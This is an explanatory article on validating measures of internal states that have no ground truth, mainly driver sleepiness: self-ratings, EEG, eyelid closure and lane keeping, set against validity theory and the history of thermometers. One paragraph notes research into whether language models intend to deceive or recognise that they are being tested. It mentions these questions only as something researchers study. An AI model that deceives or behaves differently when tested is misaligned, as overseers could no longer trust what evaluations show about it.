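# Behavioural Measures of Internal States Without Ground Truth, from Driver Fatigue to AI Systems

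## What it means for an internal state to have no ground truth

Pain and sleepiness are internal states, conditions of a person that nobody else can observe. Doctors, psychologists and engineers infer them from what people do, what they say, or physical signals such as brain activity. Someone can check a metal detector by digging, but can check a measure of sleepiness only against another measure of sleepiness, which may also be wrong. Such states have no ground truth, that is, no record that people accept as correct and can use to score other measures.

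Driver fatigue shows the problem because several measures of it can be taken at once and disagree. Suppose a woman has been driving on a motorway since midnight. She tells an experimenter in the passenger seat that she feels alert, but a camera shows her eyelids drooping. Electrodes on her scalp pick up a few seconds of the slow rhythms that come with drowsiness, mixed with the faster ones of ordinary wakefulness. The car stays in the middle of its lane. All of these measures may be right, because people use the word "fatigue" for at least three different things.

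### Felt sleepiness, the drive to sleep and impaired performance

Felt sleepiness is what the driver notices and can report. The physiological drive to sleep is the body's need for sleep, which builds up with time awake and rises and falls with the body clock. Impaired performance, such as slow reactions, missed signals or weaving, is what endangers other road users. Boitard, Mazurie and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same division in *Evaluating Electroencephalogram-Based Predictive Model for Drowsiness Measurement to Reduce Accident Risk*, the protocol for a sleep-deprivation study in Bordeaux, where they call the three introspective, physiological and manifest sleepiness. Some authors reserve the word "fatigue" for a different state. *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?* defines it as a progressive exhaustion of capacities linked with effort, which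 a driver could presumably suffer after hours of city traffic without being sleepy.

Three instruments recur in this research. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) is a self-rating from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). In the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a person responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at irregular intervals, often for ten minutes. Slow or missed responses count as lapses. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Drowsiness tends to increase activity in the slower alpha and theta rhythms.

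A measure can be good for one kind of fatigue and poor for another. The KSS is almost the only direct measure of felt sleepiness, but it has known weaknesses as a measure of the drive to sleep. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* explains that people who sleep too little for a long time forget what full alertness is like and may rate their sleepiness too low, while people in dull surroundings tend to rate it higher. *A Hybrid Approach to Detect Driver Drowsiness Utilizing Physiological Signals* points out that being asked the question may also wake a driver up a little. In some illnesses, sleep can come without the feeling of sleepiness. *Exploring SLEEPINESS through home monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG* mentions reports of this in Parkinson's patients, who fall asleep suddenly. A separate empirical literature examines how much such errors matter for the KSS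 in ordinary drivers.

Lane keeping, by contrast, directly measures one part of driving performance but is only loosely related to the drive to sleep. A driver under heavy sleep pressure may hold her lane for a while by effort, and a rested one may drift in a crosswind. So the woman on the motorway may report honestly and accurately how she feels, and drive adequately for the moment, while her body is close to sleep.

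### Scoring one measure against another

The drooping eyelids, the steering and the spoken answer are all behavioural proxies, observable actions or outputs that stand in for the internal state. To assess a proxy, researchers compare it with a reference measure, which they treat as correct for the study. A reference measure need not be ground truth, though the phrase "gold standard" blurs the difference. Boitard and colleagues apply that phrase both to EEG analysis and to the maintenance of wakefulness test, in which a participant lies in a dim, quiet room for up to 40 minutes and tries to stay awake. Their study, which was still in analysis when the protocol was published, is to compare a five-level EEG scale of sleepiness with this test. But a technician uses the EEG to judge when the participant has fallen asleep, so the scale and its reference draw on the same signal. An earlier validation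 of an algorithm that automates the scale involved 15 people in a driving simulator and used an expert's visual reading of the EEG recordings as the reference.

Reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same result, is easier to establish. But two experts with the same training may agree closely on every recording and still share the same mistake.

Three further numbers matter for a yes-or-no measure, such as a drowsiness alarm. The table shows invented results for 1,000 drives.

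| | Driver drowsy | Driver alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 80 | 90 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of drowsy drivers for whom the alarm sounds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of alert drivers for whom it stays silent, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Prevalence is how common the state is, here 100 of 1,000 drives, or 10%. It strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. In the table, 80 of the 170 alarms are correct, or 47%. If only 1% of the drivers were drowsy, the same device would give about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

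All of these calculations depend on how the researchers sorted the drives into drowsy and alert. If they used the drivers' self-ratings, a sensitivity of 80% means that the alarm sounded for 80 of the 100 drivers who called themselves sleepy, and an alarm that caught drowsiness the driver hadn't noticed would count as a false alarm. Statisticians can allow for an imperfect reference, but they have to make assumptions about how its errors arise.

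### Construct validity and its causal rival

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. They usually validated a test by correlating its scores with an independent criterion for the same people. This works when the criterion is what the tester cares about. An employer who wants to predict output on the job, for example, does not need to know what attribute a test with wooden blocks measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the method fails when the criterion is only another sign of the attribute. Hours since the last meal are an inadequate criterion of hunger, in the sense of tissue need, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent. Hours awake are similarly inadequate as a criterion of sleepiness because they leave out the time of day and differences between people.

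In their more telling example, researchers want to know whether patients who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid, and they use a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. He had seemed easy-going, but he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that decided the rating. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the ratings correlate, researchers can conclude that both reflect some common factor, and calling the ratings a "criterion" adds nothing to that conclusion.

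Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating the interpretation of a test against a whole theory. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in test performance. It gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers derive predictions from the network and test them against the scores. In one invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone might mean that the test measures anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. The ambition interpretation looks weak if the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Researchers can also compare groups that ought to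 differ, run experiments that change the state on purpose, and watch how people arrive at their answers.

A measure of the drive to sleep would have to rise after a lost night, fall after recovery sleep and follow the body clock, and it should not change much just because the road is dull. How well a measure reflects the state is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how one might put bounds on it. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%.

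The method has a weakness, which its inventors admit. When two measures that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct, and the theorist has some freedom over what to revise. People also have to share the theory. If a test's author counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness, evidence that the test measures aggressiveness will not convince someone who means only physical assault. Similarly, a sleep physician and a road-safety engineer may mean different things by "fatigue". The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, whose criticism is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, accepts the method in principle but finds that happiness researchers often skip the theory and rely on what respondents believe happiness is, which reduces the method to a technical exercise with correlations.

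*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not part of the definition. A dashboard clock shows why that might be attractive. On night drives, drivers get sleepier as the hour gets later, so the clock's reading predicts their sleepiness fairly well, but their sleepiness does not affect the reading. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017), a psychologist's explanation of the idea, describes two kinds of case where validity is in doubt. In the first, the attribute plainly exists but nobody is sure that it causes the readings. In the second, it is unclear whether the attribute exists, and if it does not, no device can measure it.

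The causal definition better describes what people want from a measure, but it is less help in finding out whether they have it. To show that sleepiness causes a change in the score, researchers have to keep people awake, let them sleep, and rule out boredom and caffeine, which is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl had already asked for. The definition is also easy to satisfy. Lane drift counts as a valid measure of sleepiness because sleepiness exists and makes cars drift, however much wind and road camber add to the drift. The two views differ most over an attribute that does not exist. Researchers could build a well-supported network around it over many years, but on the causal view every test of it would have been invalid from the start.

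### How thermometers improved without a standard

Either way, researchers seem to need a trustworthy measure of the state before they can check any measure of it. Physicists once had this problem with temperature, and the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how they dealt with it in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, explains why the problem is circular. A physicist wants to know the temperature, X, but can only observe the height of a liquid in a tube, Y. To infer X from Y she needs a law, X = f(Y), but to test that law she would already need to know X.

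The circle had practical consequences, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed. Their makers set them all to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but the readings in between differed. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to find the most accurate liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so mercury seemed the best. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton disputed this in 1808, and neither man could check it without a thermometer he trusted.

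Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter of the 1840s, left theories of heat aside and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, reasoning that a real property cannot have two values in one situation. Mercury thermometers failed this test. At a point where the air thermometer gave 350°C, a mercury thermometer in ordinary glass read 354.0 and one in crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but had not proved it correct. He still used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for the air in its thin tubes, which was tolerable because so little air was involved.

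Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can then correct it. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, retells how temperature measurement began. People first ranked things as hotter or colder by touch. They noticed that fluids expand roughly in step with these sensations and built thermoscopes, instruments without a numbered scale that show only more or less heat. Nobody would have trusted a thermoscope that constantly contradicted touch. But once people had some trust in the instrument, they could use it to correct touch, for instance by showing that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, even though they feel colder. Numbered thermometers then refined the thermoscope. Cronbach and Meehl had used the same history in 1955 to show how a test can become better than the criterion first used to validate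 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether all this brought physicists closer to the true temperature. Chang holds that we can't judge progress by truth, because we have no access to temperature except through instruments. Isaac replies that when methods based on different theories give the same number, as early twentieth-century methods did for the number of particles in a mole, the agreement is evidence of something fixed in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a standing worry that the methods in such arguments may share a bias. Isaac also limits his argument to measures on which the distances between values are meaningful. It is doubtful that the KSS qualifies, because nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 5 is as large as the step from 7 to 9.

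Self-ratings of sleepiness play the role that the sensation of heat played in the development of thermometers. EEG or reaction times might eventually be used to correct self-ratings, but they must first agree with them most of the time. Sleep researchers have something like a fixed point in the moment a person falls asleep, but they don't yet have a measure comparable to Regnault's air thermometers, which gave consistent readings even when they were built differently.

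The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Researchers ask how confident a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) is in its answer, whether it intends to deceive, and whether it recognises that it is being tested, and they have mostly its outputs to go on. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving such models human personality and intelligence tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot is dead. No one doubts that drivers get sleepy, but researchers also have to find out whether a model has the state they are trying to measure in anything like the human sense.

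## The driver's own rating as the reference

The simplest way to find out how sleepy a driver feels is to ask her. Researchers most often do this with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), and many then use the answers as the reference for evaluating cameras, electrodes and steering sensors.

Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, recalls that he and his colleagues developed the scale after field studies of paper-mill workers and train drivers. They thought the endpoints of many other scales were too vague, so for the top of theirs they chose a state everyone would recognise, the struggle to stay awake. It serves as a fixed point, a little like the boiling point of water on a thermometer. At first only the odd numbers had labels, and a later version labelled the rest. The wording varies slightly between studies. The labels below come from *Auditive beta stimulation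 as a countermeasure against driver fatigue*, which used the scale on day and night drives. The last column gives Åkerstedt's interpretation of the levels.

| Rating | Label | Åkerstedt's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extremely alert | Rare |
| 2 | Very alert | Rare |
| 3 | Alert | Normal in the daytime |
| 4 | Fairly alert | Normal in the daytime |
| 5 | Neither alert nor sleepy | "Mushiness", typical of morning shifts |
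| 6 | Some signs of sleepiness | "Mushiness", typical of morning shifts |
| 7 | Sleepy, but no effort to keep alert | – |
| 8 | Sleepy, some effort to keep alert | Dangerous |
| 9 | Very sleepy, great effort to keep alert, fighting sleep | Dangerous |

In driving studies, drivers usually give a numerical rating aloud about every five minutes, covering the time since the last one. *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors*, a review, describes several studies with five-minute intervals and one with two-minute intervals. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, drivers gave a rating every 15 minutes that covered only the previous five, so two-thirds of the drive went unrated.

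### Ratings that predict trouble on the road

Åkerstedt's group first tested the scale in the laboratory. People rated themselves every two hours, either while moving about freely or while sitting and looking at a spot on a screen. As their ratings neared the top of the scale, alpha activity in their EEG increased and their eyes began to move slowly. Both changes were clearer when they sat still.

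Later tests took place on real roads at night, with a driving instructor in the front seat. On a motorway, when a driver gave a rating of 9, the instructor tended to stop the drive within five minutes. On a country road, a driver who gave a 9 had a 25% chance of crossing a lane marking in the next five minutes. Åkerstedt concludes that self-ratings are by far the most sensitive indicator of worsening performance, especially at the wheel, and quotes his colleague Jim Horne's line that "people know when they are sleepy". He adds that other researchers hotly contested that line. Åkerstedt is defending his own scale, but he also spent years looking for a physiological measure that would work better, and he says the field still needs one.

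The standard citation for the scale's validity is *Validation of the Karolinska sleepiness scale against performance and EEG variables* (Kaida, Takahashi and colleagues, 2006). Åkerstedt was a co-author. Sixteen healthy women aged 33 to 43 rated their sleepiness, did the PVT and took two EEG tests in each of eight sessions a day for three days. One EEG test measured the power of their alpha and theta rhythms. The other compared alpha power with the eyes open and closed, a ratio that shifts as people get drowsy. Reaction times, lapses and the EEG measures all changed significantly as the ratings rose, and the mean correlation between ratings and lapses was 0.56.

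Kaida and colleagues take the correlation of 0.56 between ratings and lapses as a sign of high validity. It means that the two share about 31% of their variance (0.56²), which is respectable for a one-question scale but leaves most of the variation in lapses unexplained. We can't tell from the correlation which measure is responsible for the rest. Kaida and colleagues also suggest using the KSS as a proxy for EEG or performance, although other researchers use EEG as a proxy for sleepiness.

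A driver's next actions are harder to predict from a rating. Anderson, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Feeling sleepy?*, had 16 night-shift workers drive round a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night's work, when they had slept for less than half an hour on average. The drivers stopped every 15 minutes to rate themselves. An observer who did not know whether the driver had slept or worked that night sat beside them with a second brake pedal and braked when a crash looked likely.

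The observer had to brake in 11 of the 15-minute blocks, ten of them after a night shift. Each extra point on the KSS multiplied the odds of emergency braking in the next 15 minutes by 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.9). The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen block that led to an emergency had a higher rating than a randomly chosen block that did not. Drivers had given a rating of at least 7 before every emergency, so a cut-off of 7 would have flagged all of them, along with about a quarter of the blocks that led to no emergency.

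Some of this success comes from the design, because the two drives were so different. By a rough calculation, knowing only which drive a block came from would give an AUC of about 0.72. The ratings did clearly better than that, but the result is only approximate because it rests on at most 11 blocks. The observer could presumably also see how tired a driver looked, which may have affected the decision to brake.

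The ratings were much worse at predicting when a wheel would cross a lane marking. Each extra point raised the odds by only 22%, and the AUC was 0.65. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is mostly because lane crossings are a poor sign of sleepiness, since drivers leave their lane for many reasons. The counts support this, as drivers crossed the markings 117 times after a night shift and 105 times after a night's sleep. The AUC was also 0.65 for microsleeps, defined as at least three seconds of slow EEG activity. Wind and steering habits can't explain that result, and the researchers think drivers may be poor at telling when they are about to fall asleep, even if they know they are sleepy.

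An earlier meta-analysis by the same group, mostly of simulator and laboratory studies, supports the same conclusion. It found that ratings during driving correlated 0.70 with eye measures of drowsiness and 0.74 with brain measures. People also rate themselves consistently. *Exploratory study of the acute and mid-term effects* cites an experiment in which the same people twice stayed awake for 36 hours. Their KSS scores agreed closely between the two sessions (intraclass correlation 0.90), though consistent ratings can still be inaccurate.

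### Sleep loss that people stop feeling

These studies followed people for a few days at most, and usually after a single bad night. Many drivers sleep too little for weeks.

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. They gave some of them eight, six or four hours in bed a night for 14 days, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. Lapses kept accumulating in the six-hour and four-hour groups, which by the end had deficits equal to those from up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first, then hardly changed, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to soon.works' summary of the study, *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, fourteen short nights raised scores on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, another self-rating, by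 about one unit, and three days without sleep raised them by more than two.

If such ratings were the reference, an alarm that responded to the growing number of lapses would seem to give more and more false alarms over the fortnight.

Van Dongen and colleagues infer that the participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the sleepiness ratings, because a person can notice that her reactions are slow without feeling sleepier. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, people who had lost some sleep correctly reported that they were performing worse. That experiment was milder, however, and according to its report, awareness may fade as short nights accumulate.

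Van Dongen and colleagues also measured delta power, the strength of the slow waves in deep sleep, which many researchers take as a marker of the body's need for sleep. It rose early in the fortnight and then hardly changed, much as the ratings did, while the lapses followed a different pattern. If delta power does reflect the drive to sleep, the participants may have been reporting that drive fairly accurately while their performance got worse for some other reason. Van Dongen and colleagues propose that every hour awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day has a harmful effect on the brain, and that these effects build up. The number of such hours predicted lapses well in all their groups.

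Other experiments have mostly found the same early rise in felt sleepiness. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men slept too little for a week. Their average KSS rating rose from 3.2 before the restriction to 3.8 after one short night and 4.7 after four. It was still 4.7 after seven, on the alert side of "neither alert nor sleepy". But *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes an exception among the earlier studies, in which sleepiness did not rise after the first short night but then built up strongly. Little is known about longer periods of restriction. Smith, Wusk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effects of six weeks of chronic sleep restriction with weekend recovery* that few studies have gone beyond two weeks.

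A recent study of sleep apnoea seems to show an even bigger failure of self-report. People with apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too little at night, which breaks up their sleep. Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, put 51 professional male drivers with suspected apnoea through a 50-minute simulated drive. The drivers' sleepiness scores did not correlate with how many drowsiness-related accidents they had (r = −0.02). The time they spent drowsy, estimated from camera measurements of eye closure, did correlate with the number of accidents (r = 0.46).

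However, the study did not analyse KSS ratings. Its self-report measure was the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, which asks how likely a person is to doze off in various everyday situations and reflects a general tendency over recent weeks. Such a score is unlikely to predict closely what happens in a single 50-minute drive. Professional drivers also have a reason to understate their sleepiness, since they could lose their licence if they answer honestly. Aksoy and colleagues discuss this at length, though they cite a study in which telling patients about the consequences for their licence changed their scores only a little.

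The comparison also favoured the camera over the questionnaire. An accident counted as drowsiness-related only if it happened while the camera system registered drowsiness, or within 30 seconds afterwards. Aksoy and colleagues reply correctly that the camera and the simulator were separate systems, but they used the camera's output to decide which accidents to count. In the group with more severe apnoea, the median driver was drowsy by the camera's measure for 33 of the 50 minutes. Even if his accidents had happened at random moments, about two-thirds of them would have counted. Aksoy and colleagues did repeat one analysis with all accidents, but it concerned the severity of apnoea, so it doesn't show whether eye closure predicts accidents better than a questionnaire does.

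### Changes over a night and differences between people

Self-ratings seem to work best when the same person gives them over several hours. A driver whose rating rises from 4 to 8 in one night has compared two states she remembers, and she probably is sleepier. In *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, people who stayed awake overnight felt more pressure to sleep by the first afternoon, before their lapses had measurably increased. So after a normal night's sleep, people can feel sleepier before they start to lapse more often.

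After two weeks of short nights, a driver may have forgotten what full alertness is like. That fits the flat self-ratings in the sleep-restriction studies, although the delta-power result allows another explanation.

Comparing ratings between people is harder still. One driver may give a 6 to the same sleepiness that another gives an 8, and two equally sleepy people can drive very differently. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that people differ in how vulnerable they are to sleep loss, in a consistent, trait-like way. So researchers who pool ratings from many drivers mix up how sleepy the drivers were, how they used the scale and how badly sleepiness affects them. Kaida and colleagues avoided part of the problem by following each woman through 24 sessions.

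Åkerstedt found something similar in a study of sleep quality in 350 women. Their ratings of one particular night matched that night's sleep recording rather well, but their answers about how they usually slept had no relation to the recording. The KSS resembles the question about a particular night, while the Epworth scale resembles the question about usual sleep. This is another reason not to count the apnoea study as evidence against the KSS.

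Asking for a rating may also rouse the driver, since Åkerstedt warns that stimulation raises alertness for a while. In one simulator study he describes, realistic rumble strips reduced sleepiness for about five minutes, which is also the usual gap between ratings. Nobody has shown that a short question has as much effect as a rumble strip, but if it has even some of that effect, an experimenter who asks every five minutes may never see the driver as she would be alone. If the experimenter asks less often, the driver may doze off and recover between ratings.

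### When developers correct the reference

Companies that build drowsiness detectors know these problems and handle them differently. *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight people from car makers, suppliers and test organisations. The interviews were part of MEDIATOR, a European project on systems that decide whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive. Most developers used the KSS as their standard for fatigue. European law also uses the scale to test drowsiness warnings, which has reinforced the habit.

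But developers divided the scale at different points. "Alert" could mean ratings of 1–4, 1–5 or 1–6, and "fatigued" could mean 6–9, 7–9 or 8–9. Some developers treated 6 and 7 as a third class, and some left those ratings out.

The choice of cutoff can change a result a great deal. Suppose an alarm sounds for 30% of the drivers who rate themselves 6, 60% of those at 7, and 90% of those at 8 or 9, with equal numbers of drivers at each level. The same device, tested on the same drivers, has a sensitivity of 68% if fatigue starts at 6, 80% if it starts at 7, and 90% if it starts at 8. A developer who sets the cutoff at 8 and excludes the drivers at 6 and 7 also gets 90%, but alarms for the excluded drivers no longer count as false. Those drivers are the hardest to classify, and the device would still have to classify them on a real road.

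Some of the developers went further and adjusted or dropped ratings that they considered clearly incorrect. This is understandable, because using a rating of 3 from a driver whose head is nodding would train the system to call her alert. But a developer can only know that the 3 is wrong by trusting other evidence, such as the nodding head, closed eyes or a drifting car. That evidence then becomes the reference for that drive, even if the published result still gives the KSS as the standard.

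The danger is greatest when the developer corrects ratings using the same sign that the device measures. If both rely on the driver's eyelids, for example, the corrections will tend to move the reference towards the device's answer, and the device will look more accurate than it is. The corrections will also miss some mistakes. A driver who says 3 with her eyes wide open may be just as wrong, but her rating stays because nothing about her looks odd.

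*Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* is more open about how its reference was made. Its developers had found that drivers often judged their own drowsiness badly, so they had two trained operators rate the driver as well, from the driving and a video of the face. They took the average of the three ratings as the real level, counting 7 or more as drowsy and 5 or less as alert. A driver who rates herself 5 while both operators say 8 averages 7 and enters the data as drowsy. Because the operators supply two of the three ratings, the reference is mostly an observer's judgement, which has problems of its own.

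Developers may have good reason to discard a rating, such as when a driver has read the scale backwards or stopped paying attention to the question. They could set the rule for discarding ratings before they look at the device's output, have someone who hasn't seen that output apply it, and publish the results with and without the discarded ratings. If the device's accuracy depends heavily on excluding those ratings, it has not really been tested against self-report.

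### Feeling, impairment and crash risk

One MEDIATOR interviewee rejected self-ratings altogether and argued that only driving performance can show fatigue. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* makes the same case at length. A drowsiness detector exists to prevent accidents, so Optalert thinks its makers should test it against impairment, meaning a rise in the risk that a driver fails to brake, stay in lane or respond in some other way. Drivers can feel tired without being impaired, or be impaired without feeling tired.

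Optalert sells a rival measure. Its infrared glasses track the eyelids, and Anderson and colleagues used them to compute a drowsiness score in the track study. The company therefore gains if car makers lose faith in the KSS, but its argument is still a good one for someone who wants to prevent crashes.

Still, impairment is a less clear-cut standard than Optalert suggests. Its proposed track test keeps people awake for 34 hours and counts them as impaired if they leave their lane twice within 15 minutes. Few drivers have been awake for that long. Anderson and colleagues, who counted smaller deviations, found nearly as many after a night's sleep as after a night shift, so a rested driver could sometimes fail such a test for reasons unrelated to sleep. And a warning is most useful before performance fails. If a driver feels sleepy at two in the morning, stops for a nap and never leaves her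 lane, an alarm at two would count as false in a test based only on lane departures.

A driver's own rating is the best reference for how sleepy she feels, much as a patient's report is for pain. She may misuse the scale or lie, but no camera can measure the feeling more directly. Her rating is a weaker reference for crash risk. Ratings are reasonable evidence of that risk for a driver who slept normally the night before, has no reason to hide her sleepiness and is getting sleepier as the night goes on, but they are poor evidence for a lorry driver in his third week of short nights whose licence may depend on what he says. For him, researchers need signs that don't depend on what he notices or is willing to report.

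## Judging driver fatigue from the eyes, the face and the steering

A lorry driver who no longer notices his sleepiness, or won't admit to it, still has to keep his eyes open and his lorry in its lane. Researchers can measure how well he does both without interrupting him or relying on what he reports. But eyelids, faces and steering also change for reasons unrelated to sleepiness.

### Measuring the eyelids

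PERCLOS is the percentage of time, within a set window, that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. A camera takes pictures of the eyes several times a second, and software measures the gap between the eyelids in each picture. A picture counts as "closed" if the gap is less than 20% of the gap when the eyes are wide open, and PERCLOS is the percentage of pictures in the window that are closed.

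Suppose a driver's eyelids are past the 80% mark for 6 seconds in one minute, with 1.5 seconds from 15 ordinary blinks and 4.5 from three slow closures. Her PERCLOS is 6/60, or 10%. Some researchers leave out ordinary blinks, which gives 4.5/60, or 7.5%. An alert driver with the same 15 blinks and no slow closures would score 2.5% by the first method and zero by the second.

Researchers also differ over the other choices. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) lists studies that count an eye as closed at 70% or 75% instead of 80%, and studies that count it as closed whenever the camera can't find the pupil. Studies that exclude blinks set the maximum length of a blink at 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. Cameras record from 2 to 120 pictures a second, and the slowest are too slow to distinguish a blink from a longer closure. In one experiment, 22 people used two devices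 after a night without sleep. One device showed their eyes closing more, but the other, which took only three pictures a second, showed no change.

PERCLOS should rise with fatigue because the eyelids droop as people drift towards sleep. It also predicts slow responses to sounds, so it reflects more than the fact that people with closed eyes miss visual signals however alert they are.

A related measure is blink duration, which researchers usually time from the moment the lid is halfway down to the moment it is halfway up again. Sleepy people blink more slowly, but the difference is small. *Video-based observer rated sleepiness versus self-reported subjective sleepiness in real road driving* (Ahlstrom, Fors and colleagues, 2015) used driving clips to test observers. Blinks in those clips lasted 104 milliseconds on average when drivers called themselves alert and 126 when they called themselves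 very sleepy. The standard deviations were 22 and 30 milliseconds, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the durations followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen "very sleepy" clip would have longer blinks than a randomly chosen "alert" one about 72% of the time.

### Where PERCLOS works and where it fails

PERCLOS has done best in the laboratory. In 1998 Dinges and colleagues kept ten people awake for 42 hours and found that it followed their lapses on the PVT more closely than any other measure tested. Later experiments mostly supported this finding, but the results are more mixed when people do more complicated tasks. These examples come from Abe's review.

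| Task | Participants | Cause of sleepiness | PERCLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVT | 24 adults | 40 hours awake | Rose along with lapses |
| Driving simulator | 20 professional drivers | 24 hours awake | Rose |
| Driving simulator | 41 adults in three groups | 0, 2 or 4 hours less sleep | No change |
| Closed track | 16 adults aged 21–33 | 29 hours awake | Rose |
| Closed track | 17 adults aged 50–65 | 29 hours awake | No change |
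| Simulated drone control | 10 adults | Up to 28 hours awake | No change |

After a night without sleep, the older drivers on the track strayed more within their lane, but their eyes stayed open, so an alarm that relied on PERCLOS would have missed them. Abe suggests that sleepiness had made them inattentive without bringing them close to falling asleep.

The failure with moderate drowsiness matters more, because far more people drive after a short night than after no sleep. PERCLOS is also only weakly related to lane keeping when fatigue is mild or moderate. However, another simulator study found higher PERCLOS after four hours of sleep than after eight. The aviation result is harder to interpret because it comes from a single study, which also found no rise in PERCLOS during the PVT, where other researchers had repeatedly found one. The researchers attributed this to the high variability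 of their readings, so the equipment may explain the result, rather than the flying task.

In driving studies, other measures often do better than PERCLOS. Two simulator studies linked crashes more closely to blink duration than to PERCLOS. Higher PERCLOS usually goes with more wandering in the lane, but the evidence is mixed on whether it goes with more crashes or slower braking.

PERCLOS can also rise for reasons other than sleepiness. It increases the longer a person does a monotonous task, although this effect is strongest at night and after a long time awake, so monotony may partly reveal existing sleepiness. It also rose quickly when researchers lowered people's blood oxygen in an altitude chamber. The MEDIATOR guidelines by Ahlström and colleagues call PERCLOS a strong indicator of sleepiness in heavily averaged data, but warn that it fails over short periods and in comparisons between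 individuals.

### Lane position and steering corrections

The usual measure of lane keeping is the standard deviation of lateral position, which describes how far a car wanders from its average path. A sensor records the car's distance from the middle of the lane at regular intervals. Suppose an alert driver's readings are −10, 5, 0, −5 and 10 centimetres, where a minus sign means left of the middle. Their standard deviation is about 7 centimetres. A sleepy driver with readings of −40, 20, 0, −20 and 40 centimetres has the same average position but a standard deviation of about 28. Because the measure reflects only variation, a driver who stays exactly 30 centimetres to the right of the middle scores zero, even if she is close to the verge.

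Sleepiness should make a car wander because driving straight takes constant small corrections. A sleepy driver notices the drift later and then has to turn the wheel further. Researchers look for this in the standard deviation of the steering-wheel angle and in the rate of steering reversals, which is how often the driver changes the direction of turning. *The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system* (2019) cites an algorithm that used only the steering angle and detected drowsiness at least six seconds before the car left its lane.

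That study also compared steering data with camera data. Twenty people drove a simulator for about four hours between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., and a trained observer rated their drowsiness from video of their faces about every ten minutes. The researchers trained one model on lane and steering data and another on about 45 measures from a camera facing the driver. During training, the first model reached an average accuracy of 95% and the second 99%. These figures are probably too high, because the three-minute stretches of data overlapped by two minutes, so a model could be tested on data it had mostly seen already. The researchers knew that such figures can be misleadingly high, and they kept two drivers' data aside for a separate test. The camera model also did better on that test, and a model that used both sources did best.

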